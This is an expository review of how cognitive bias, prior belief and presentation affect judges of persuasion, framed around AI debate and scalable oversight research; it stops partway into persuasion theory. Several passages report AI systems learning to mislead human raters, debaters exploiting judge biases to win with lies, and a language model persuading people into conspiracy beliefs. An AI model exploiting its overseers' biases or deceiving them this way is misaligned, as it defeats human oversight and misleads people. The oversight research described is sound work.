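# Cognitive Bias, Prejudice and Social Influence in Judging Arguments, and Methods for Reducing Them

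## Judging by persuasion, and what counts as a bias

Persuasion-based judging is any procedure that settles a question by which side convinces a judge. Jurors do this when they choose between a prosecutor's account and a defence lawyer's, and a journal editor does it when weighing an author's claims against a reviewer's objections. The judge usually knows less about the matter than the people arguing, which is why the judge hears them. This also makes the procedure risky, because a judge who cannot check the answer has to rely on the arguments, and the arguments for a wrong answer can be convincing.

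AI developers face a version of this problem. They train models towards outputs that people rate highly, which works as long as people give better outputs higher ratings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper on handing safety research to AI systems, argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear test of success. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for a way around this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes their question as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

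### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a judge, who then picks a winner. In the form that many experiments use, a debate runs like this:

1. The experimenter poses a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and assigns one answer to each debater.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for its answer.
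3. The debaters take turns adding arguments and attacking each other's, up to some limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict, either as a choice or as a probability for each answer.
5. If the aim is training, the verdict becomes the reward. One side's gain is the other's loss, so over many debates each system learns to produce whatever wins.

In the original proposal, by contrast, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters assign the answers so that one debater is right and the other wrong, which lets them measure how often the judge can tell. Irving and colleagues also expected human time to run short, so they suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used this kind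 of training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where models learned by debating against themselves.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a detailed version with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. The judge needs something like this to check the debaters' claims against. If two people have seen a coin land, for example, their debate about the result cannot help a third person who has no evidence to check.

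On each turn the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to go on. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and stops at 80% scores about −0.42 if that answer is right and −2.42 if it is wrong. Stopping at 99% on the wrong answer costs more than 6 points. Under this rule judges do best on average by reporting what they actually believe, and the small charge per round discourages them from dragging the debate out until they have seen the whole story.

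The closest human institution is the adversarial trial, in which each lawyer argues one side as hard as the rules allow. Michael and colleagues review the standard complaints about it, including that the better lawyer may win whatever the facts and that prosecutors usually have more money than defendants. A developer can remove much of that imbalance by having the same model argue both sides. Michael and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth.

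### Consultancy

To find out what the opponent adds in a debate, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. The experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In their version, the consultant gets twice a debater's length allowance, so the judge has as much to read per round as in a debate.

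They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ordinary training method, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. In both, a person who knows less than the model has to rely on what it tells them. But a consultant arguing for the wrong answer misleads the judge on purpose, whereas a model under ordinary training may gradually learn to mislead people because doing so earns higher ratings.

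One objection is that forcing a consultant to defend answers it would reject makes consultancy too easy to beat, because a real adviser is probably right more than half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the forced positions. In its "open consultancy", a model produces its own answer and then argues for it. In its "proposer-critic debate", a second model may agree or disagree with that answer, so it works more like a checker than an advocate. The choice of baseline affects how to interpret any claim that debate helps, and experimental results so far are mixed.

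### Why winning might go with being right

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) state the hope behind debate as the hypothesis that optimal play, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. This hypothesis rests on another claim, from the original proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

This plainly holds in some settings. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. The debater must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. The opponent picks out a wrong half, the first debater has to split that half in turn, and so on, until the two disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can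 test. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about *n* of these steps, so even a false claim about an enormous range is quickly reduced to one the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues generalise the point using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge with a modest (polynomial) amount of computing time can solve problems in the class NP, those whose solutions come with a short proof, by checking one unopposed answer. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, they can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers think it is far larger.

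They call this an analogy, and a real debate differs from it mainly in the judge. A person might get the last step wrong, which the judge in the theorem never does. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Also, not every question can be reduced to a single checkable point. Many depend on a dozen weak considerations that someone has to add up, and people are bad at that.

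Judges also fail through simple misunderstanding. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a layperson misunderstood the question and backed the liar. The honest debater could have cleared this up in a sentence but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions.

Irving and Askell mention in passing that cognitive biases, prejudice and social influence create difficulties for persuasion, and that psychologists, communication researchers and neuroscientists are increasingly studying these factors and ways of reducing them. This matters because, on their account, debate may amplify a judge's weaknesses as readily as strengths. Investigating these effects, however, requires a way to tell when a judge has gone wrong.

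### Bayes' rule as the benchmark

Calling a judgement biased implies some idea of what the unbiased judgement would have been. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress the importance of an optimal model for measuring bias, and the one they turn to is Bayesian belief revision. Its central rule is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has probability *p*, the odds on it are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule is then

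odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose two judges hear the same case, one starting with a probability of 0.2 that the claim is true and the other with 0.8. They see evidence that is four times likelier if the claim is true. The sceptic's odds go from 1/4 to 1, a probability of 0.5, and the believer's go from 4 to 16, a probability of about 0.94. Both have followed the rule exactly and moved in the same direction, but they still disagree. A third judge who started at 0.1 would end at about 0.31 and find against the claim, also without mishandling the evidence. More evidence of this kind would eventually bring their probabilities close together. Three independent pieces of the same strength would take the sceptic from 0.2 to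 0.94, but a debate may well end before then.

So disagreement between judges does not show bias, and neither does a verdict that matches what the judge thought beforehand. Bayes' rule covers only the step from prior belief to conclusion, and the prior itself can be badly wrong. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by using fiction, so their judges had almost nothing to go on before the debate. In 91% of cases, the judges' initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. This made for a clean test of the arguments, but the results provide little evidence about judges who arrive with firm opinions.

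Two people who move in opposite directions on the same evidence need not be irrational. Suppose a witness supports the claim. The believer thinks this witness tells the truth 80% of the time, and the sceptic thinks the witness lies 80% of the time. The testimony multiplies the believer's odds by 4, raising the probability from 0.8 to roughly 0.94, and divides the sceptic's odds by 4, lowering the probability from 0.2 to roughly 0.06. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that some real instances of people moving apart fit a normative account of belief revision. According to a review of earlier work in *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), this seems to require that people are unsure about a second matter, here the witness's honesty, as well as the one in dispute.

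This can excuse only so much. Suppose the sceptic at 0.2 is about to look for a piece of evidence that turns up with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The chance of finding it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and finding it would take the sceptic to 0.5. Not finding it, which has a chance of 0.68, would take the sceptic down to about 0.06. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.2, which is where the sceptic began. This holds for any prior and any evidence, so judges who follow the rule cannot expect a debate, on average, to leave them surer of what they already think. If they do expect this, something is wrong with how they will treat the evidence. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that standard Bayesian assumptions have this consequence, but argues for giving up the assumptions on the ground that predictable polarisation can be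 rational. This is a minority position, but it means the benchmark itself is open to some dispute.

### When it is right to consider the speaker

Under Bayes' rule, it is often correct to give the same claim different weight depending on who makes it, although logic textbooks often treat attention to the speaker as a fallacy. If a speaker has in the past endorsed 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, that speaker's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise an undecided judge's probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.9. If another speaker's figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability should rise only to 0.6.

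The judge may also doubt whether the reported evidence exists at all. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a modelling paper on how groups split into factions, uses a formula for this case:

new belief in *H* = P(*H* given *E*) × trust + P(*H* given not-*E*) × (1 − trust)

*H* is the claim, *E* is the reported evidence, and trust is the probability that *E* really occurred. If the judge would give *H* a probability of 0.8 knowing that *E* occurred and 0.2 knowing that it didn't, then trust of 0.9 results in a probability of 0.74 for *H*, and trust of 0.6 results in 0.56. Trust of 0.3 results in 0.38, so a judge who started at 0.5 becomes less confident in *H*, even though the speaker was arguing for it.

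Whether the judgment is biased then depends on where the trust comes from. A record of checked statements is a good basis for trust. Similarity of belief is harder to assess. In the factionalisation model, people trust each other less the further apart their beliefs are. Someone who denies what a judge has good reason to believe does seem a little less reliable, but the more the judge relies on this, the more their prior beliefs affect which evidence they consider. An accent or surname that has no bearing on accuracy is not a basis for trust.

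When an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which answer a consultant must defend, the consultant is equally likely to defend answer A whether or not A is true. The endorsement itself, apart from any arguments, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge should ignore it. An open consultant chooses its answer, so its endorsement is evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the consultant is right.

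A ratio of 1 also makes many biases measurable. If an experimenter decides at random which side goes first, the order carries no information about who is right, so any effect of order on verdicts is error. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention two similar effects in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences between options, and a number people have just seen skews their estimates, which is called anchoring. They argue that such effects also distort the human feedback companies use to train AI systems.

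### Systematic and random error

Systematic errors, which lean the same way each time, matter much more than random errors, which have no consistent direction. Suppose the arguments in a debate really support a probability of 0.70. If four judges report 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, they are all wrong, but their errors cancel out and their average is 0.70. Suppose four other judges report 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Their answers are just as scattered, but the average is 0.55, and adding a hundred similar judges would only give a more precise estimate of 0.55.

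For *n* independent judges with a shared lean *b* and individual scatter *s*, the expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *s*² / *n*

With a lean of 0.15 and scatter of 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.0325 for one judge and 0.0226 for the average of a hundred judges. Without the lean, the error of that average would be 0.0001. The formula also assumes that the judges err independently. If they talk to each other first, or are all misled by the same quotation, they share part of what looks like scatter, and averaging will not remove that part.

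The distinction also matters in training, because a model that learns from thousands of verdicts can average out their noise but learns their systematic bias as though it were the truth. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several possible sources of such bias, including idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots.

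Debaters who train against a judge make the problem worse because they can learn to exploit the judge's biases. When Irving and colleagues had programs argue over handwritten digits before a machine judge that saw only a few pixels, the successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, and acknowledges that its overall argument is not strong with current techniques. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up post from UK AISI, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of that sketch. According to the post, asking the same question enough times deals with random errors, but where people are consistently wrong, a protocol has to find different questions to ask.

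Bias can enter a verdict at many points. Judges bring prior beliefs, which may be mistaken and may affect how strong each argument looks. The order and length of the arguments, and how technical their language is, may also influence judges, even when these features are equally common on both sides. Judges react to the speaker with trust, which may or may not be deserved, and sometimes with prejudice. On a panel, they also hear what the other judges think. A hurried or untrained judge can miss a flaw that a practised one would catch. If an AI system advises them, judges may accept its answer too readily or dismiss it when it is right. When debaters train on the verdicts, the training rewards them for exploiting any of these errors that helps them win.

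## Prior beliefs: how they colour arguments and how they are corrected

Under Bayes' rule, enough good evidence will correct any wrong prior belief short of certainty. Correction is harder when the belief also affects how a judge reads the evidence. Psychologists have described three ways this happens. In biased assimilation, people find evidence stronger when it agrees with them. In belief bias, they accept faulty logic because they believe the conclusion. In motivated reasoning, they reason towards a conclusion they want to be true. All three can produce the same wrong verdict, so they are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

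### Biased assimilation

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper ran an experiment on capital punishment that much of the later work responds to. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding.

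The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.4 to the study that found deterrence and −1.8 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study followed the same pattern. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have made the two groups disagree more.

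In the experiment, students first saw a card with only the result of a study, and both groups reported moving in the direction of that result. Their views diverged only after they read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and replies. Opponents had moved 0.4 points towards the death penalty when they saw the deterrence result, but ended up 0.9 points further against it after reading the details. The criticisms gave them reasons to reject a finding they had at first accepted. Debates are designed to include criticisms of both sides, so a judge with a strong opinion will always have some criticism to use against the answer they dislike.

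Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got nearly the same ratings. Supporters scored the two studies 4.0 and −0.1 for how convincing they were, and opponents scored them −1.5 and 0.7. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial link between what people believe and how they rate evidence, across two controversial issues. Biased assimilation in this sense is therefore well established.

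The claim that mixed evidence polarises people has much weaker support. Lord and colleagues had no control group, so their experiment could not isolate the effect of the evidence. They also asked students to report how much their own attitudes had changed, which people are not good at judging. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead compared attitudes before and after has found polarisation across the group. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people only occasionally move from a moderate position to an extreme one after mixed evidence.

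### Belief bias in logic

Logic is a stricter test of whether belief interferes with judgement, because two people can reasonably disagree about how much a study on murder rates proves, but not about whether a conclusion follows from two premises.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. This argument is valid and its conclusion is believable. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives an equally valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive, a conclusion people find hard to believe.

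The experimenters constructed an invalid argument with a believable conclusion by keeping the swapped premises (no addictive things are cheap, some cigarettes are cheap) and concluding that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted in each of the three experiments.

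| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions 92% of the time, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The effect was smaller in the later experiments but still large. Students were right about 90% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but when the two conflicted they were right only 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments, below the 50% expected from guessing.

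People's beliefs affected their judgements more when arguments were invalid than when they were valid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The first is that people check the logic only if they disbelieve the conclusion. The second is that people misunderstand logical necessity, so they accept a conclusion that is merely consistent with the premises. Judges need a reason to check the logic if the first explanation is right, but they need the question explained better if the second is.

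The experimenters also recorded what students said about their reasoning. In the second experiment, 29 of the students who talked through their answers accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them had mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. So the students who got it right seem to have been looking at the argument, although Evans and colleagues point out that people may have made up their reasons afterwards.

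In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and those who accepted one were hardly more likely to accept the other. The same person sometimes reasons from the premises and sometimes from belief, so judges cannot be chosen by separating logical people from illogical ones.

Belief bias does the most damage when the right answer surprises the judge, and none when the judge finds it plausible. A judge of AI debates will face such surprises if the debaters know more than the judge does.

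### Motivated reasoning

The students in these logic experiments had nothing to gain from cigarettes being addictive, whereas in motivated reasoning the person wants a particular answer. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes the goal of being accurate from directional goals, which are wishes to reach a specific conclusion. On her account, people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find one. But they search their memory selectively, and they don't notice that they would have found different reasons if they had wanted a different conclusion.

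In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy caffeine use made no such difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor.

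Klein and Kunda assigned the motive at random, so their experiment gives cleaner evidence. Participants who expected to play a history quiz watched another player get every question right. Some expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. Those who expected a partner rated his ability higher. Those who expected an opponent still rated him above average, since they had just watched a perfect score, but they adjusted their beliefs about the task to make his performance less impressive. They thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it than the other group did.

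Asking people to be accurate sometimes helps. Kunda reviews several experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements made fewer errors, provided they knew this before seeing the evidence. But wanting to be accurate doesn't help someone who doesn't know a better way to reason. She also suggests that when people want both accuracy and a particular answer, the extra effort could increase their bias by helping them build a better case for what they want to believe. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

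### Are better reasoners more biased?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested a version of this idea with 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Each person then interpreted one table of results from a fictional study. For some people the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through a gun-control example of this kind:

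| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in about 75% of the cities with gun control and about 84% of the cities without it, so the table supports gun control. The raw counts can suggest the opposite, because crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without it, and it rose in most of the cities with gun control (223 against 75). But the groups differ in size, so one has to compare proportions. The experimenters could make the same numbers support the opposite conclusion by swapping the column headings.

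Most people (59%) got the task wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. In the gun version, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 for people with high numeracy. They concluded that numerate people accept the obvious answer when they like it and work through the table when they don't.

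Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis in advance and did not find good evidence for this effect. Participants tended to give answers that suited their politics, but this tendency did not grow with numeracy in the way the theory predicts. If the effect were real, choosing cleverer judges would be unlikely to reduce bias.

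Kahan and one of his co-authors had argued that failed replications used unrepresentative samples. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers confirmed was good enough. Across gun control and four other divisive topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and the estimated interaction between numeracy and politics was almost exactly zero. On gun control alone, the political effect was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the original result.

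Results elsewhere are mixed. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. Even the general political effect doesn't always appear. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no meaningful differences between Democrats and Republicans in how they read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

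The evidence still supports a modest tendency to misread data when the correct reading is politically unwelcome. The claim that skill makes this tendency worse does not look true in general, and judges who are good with numbers seem to do better on divisive questions too.

### Bias, or reasonable use of what one already knows?

One objection to much of this research is that a person who has good reason to believe something should be suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. If a student measures the speed of light and gets half the accepted value, the teacher is right to look for a mistake in the apparatus.

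Bayes' rule can show how far this defence goes. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder and a 70% chance that any given study is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time. If a study finds no deterrence, the judge should lower the probability that it is sound from 70% to about 55%. If it finds deterrence, the judge should raise that probability to about 78%. A judge who follows the rule perfectly will therefore rate the study that supports their belief as better, as the participants in Lord and colleagues' experiment did.

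But the contrary study should still lower this judge's belief in deterrence from 0.8 to about 0.53, and an equally good study on the other side should bring it back to 0.8. Lord and colleagues did not object to people using their beliefs to assess the studies, but they thought it was a mistake to then count that assessment as fresh support for the same beliefs.

In more complicated cases, more of what looks like bias can be reasonable. Jern and colleagues work out which relationships between hypotheses and data should make two people with opposing beliefs both more confident, which should make both less confident, and which should affect them differently. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, fitted a model of this kind to the responses of Australians and Americans who had read about the scientific consensus on climate change. Most people moved towards the consensus. A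 small group of Americans who strongly supported free markets moved away from it, which the model could explain by their distrust of climate scientists. To someone who thinks scientists are conspiring, widespread agreement among them is evidence of the conspiracy. The model doesn't show whether the distrust was itself reasonable.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make a related criticism of experimental design in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Experimenters can randomly assign the evidence people see, but not whether they are Democrats or Republicans. The two groups differ in what they want to be true, what they already believe and whom they trust, and any of these could explain a difference in how they respond to evidence.

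One way to separate them is to assign the motive at random, as Klein and Kunda did with partners and opponents, but this is hard to do with political identity. Thaler used an alternative in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He first asked people for a number they thought was equally likely to be above or below the true answer to a factual question. They then got a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than this number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and people had to say which was more likely.

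Given each person's own beliefs, a truthful source and a lying one would each say "higher" half the time. The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a Bayesian would learn nothing from it about whether the source is truthful. Yet people trusted sources more when the messages suited their politics, on topics including crime, immigration and climate change. Differences in prior belief can't explain this, because the design adjusts the message to each person's prior.

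Stagnaro and colleagues simply measured prior beliefs and adjusted for them statistically, which reduced the political effect only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than Thaler's, since a survey question captures only part of what someone believes, but it supports the same conclusion. The logic experiments are also hard to explain as good Bayesian reasoning, because participants had to judge whether a conclusion followed, and its truth had no bearing on the answer. A gap in ratings is not always a bias, but reasonable use of prior beliefs cannot explain all the results of these experiments.

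### The backfire effect

For some years the main worry about corrections was that they might strengthen the false beliefs they targeted, which became known as the backfire effect. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler gave students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction became more likely to agree that Iraq had had the weapons. In a second study, the Iraq correction did not have this effect among conservatives as a whole, but correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue raised the share of conservatives who believed it from about a third to about two thirds.

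If the backfire effect were common, it would undermine debate, because an honest debater's rebuttal would push a mistaken judge further from the truth. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested for it with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues that seemed likely to provoke it. They found no correction that reliably backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, including facts that were awkward for their side.

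Guess and Coppock reached a similar conclusion about arguments and evidence more generally. In three large experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, they randomly assigned what each person saw. Democrats who watched a video against raising the minimum wage lowered the wage they preferred by about $1.40 an hour, and Republicans who watched one in favour raised theirs by about $0.80. In the capital punishment experiment, which reused the materials from 1979, each study with evidence against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by half a point on a seven-point scale, and each study with evidence for it raised liberals' belief by 0.3 points.

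They also looked for backfire among people with extreme views and people who cared a lot about the issue. The only hint of it came in the gun control experiment, from people who thought the issue unimportant, and it disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. A more common disappointment was that views changed little. Opinions on whether to have the death penalty barely moved, even when beliefs about deterrence did.

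Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) finds the same pattern in many more experiments, with opposed groups usually moving in the same direction by similar amounts. This is compatible with biased assimilation, because people can call a study weak and still shift a little towards its conclusion. The pattern also means that a mistaken judge can usually be persuaded, although two judges who move in parallel stay as far apart as they were.

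### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston compared two instructions for reducing bias, again using the capital punishment materials. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to check, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Asking participants to consider the opposite result reduced biased assimilation much more than asking them to be objective. A second experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar outcome.

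The likely reason is that biased people already think they are being fair. When a student rejects a study because of its sample, the objection seems reasonable, and often is, but the student hasn't noticed that they would have overlooked the same flaw in a study they liked. Asking for fairness gives them nothing new to do, whereas the imagined reversal makes them compare the two cases, which would expose the double standard. This fits Kunda's point that the wish to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available. It also fits the third logic experiment, in which Evans and colleagues repeatedly told students to say yes only if the conclusion followed, yet the students still accepted 67% of the invalid but believable conclusions.

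The method works on other biases too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or low price. The price they mentioned had less influence on experts who first had to think of reasons it might be wrong. Researchers have tried something similar by having AI advisers argue for both answers.

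Considering too many alternatives can backfire, though. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was predictable. People can easily list a couple of ways that things could have gone differently, but those who had to list ten struggled, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable. A judge should probably look for only one or two good reasons against the favoured answer.

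Requiring identical ratings for both outcomes would also discard useful knowledge because, as the Bayesian example above shows, a judge with well-founded beliefs should be more suspicious of a surprising result. The instruction makes most sense for features that don't depend on the result, such as whether a quotation supports the debater's claim or whether a sample is large enough.

### Corrections and how long they last

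Considering the opposite helps with evidence that the judge has yet to assess. When the judge already believes something false, pointing out the error and giving the facts works, at least at first. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Porter and Wood ran experiments at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

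Carey and colleagues found faster decay when they tested corrections of false claims about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada (*The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks*, 2022). The corrections worked best on the people most inclined to believe the claims, but the gains did not last, even when people saw the corrections repeatedly. This hardly matters for someone who gives a verdict as soon as a debate ends, but it matters more for a judge who works on related questions for weeks and may slip back into the old belief between cases.

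A corrected claim can also keep influencing people who remember the correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that it had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. An honest debater who shows that a claim is false should therefore also say what is true, because a judge left without an explanation may fall back on the original claim.

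Accepting a correction does not always change a person's larger opinion. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Porter and Wood to test corrections of statements by Donald Trump in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). The corrections made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate, but the supporters liked him about as much as before. A judge might likewise concede every point in a rebuttal and still give the same verdict.

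### Dialogues with AI about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories look like the hardest case for correction, since believers often know a lot of supposed evidence and distrust the people who dispute it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that ordinary corrections fail because they don't address each believer's particular reasons. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), they asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

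Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later, which is unusually durable for this field. About a quarter of the believers moved below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought the theory more likely false than true, but most participants still believed it to some extent. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and found that over 99% were true and none were outright false.

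In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find the cause of the effect. The conversations reduced belief under a range of instructions, but not when the model had to persuade people without facts and evidence. Rapport and clever rhetoric do not seem to be what changes people's minds. Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trusted the model because they thought a machine would be neutral. They told some participants that the model was a human expert, and belief fell by a similar amount.

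These results are encouraging for debate, because they suggest that people with firm, mistaken beliefs respond to specific evidence. A 2026 follow-up, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, is less encouraging. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated it higher when it promoted conspiracies. The standard model, with its safeguards, had similar effects.

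People were responding to what looked like evidence and had little means of checking whether it was real. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims, also reversed the beliefs the first had created.

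## Order, length, jargon and other features of presentation

A judge who cannot check a claim must still decide how good the case for it looks, which depends partly on presentation. A debater can put the same argument first or last, spend one paragraph on it or five, and write it in plain or technical language. These choices don't change which answer is right, but they can change the verdict. The size of their effect depends on how closely the judge is reading, which is the subject of the two best-known theories of persuasion.

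### Two routes to persuasion

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced conflicting results. An expert speaker, for example, made a message more convincing in some experiments, made no difference in others and made it less convincing in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explained such results by distinguishing two ways people change their minds. On the central route, they examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of arguments. Most judgements fall between the two, and cues matter more as people think less about the arguments.

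How much people think depends on motivation and ability. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer from the material. The other doesn't care, or doesn't know the subject, and falls back on general rules about exams, such as "'a' is seldom the right answer."

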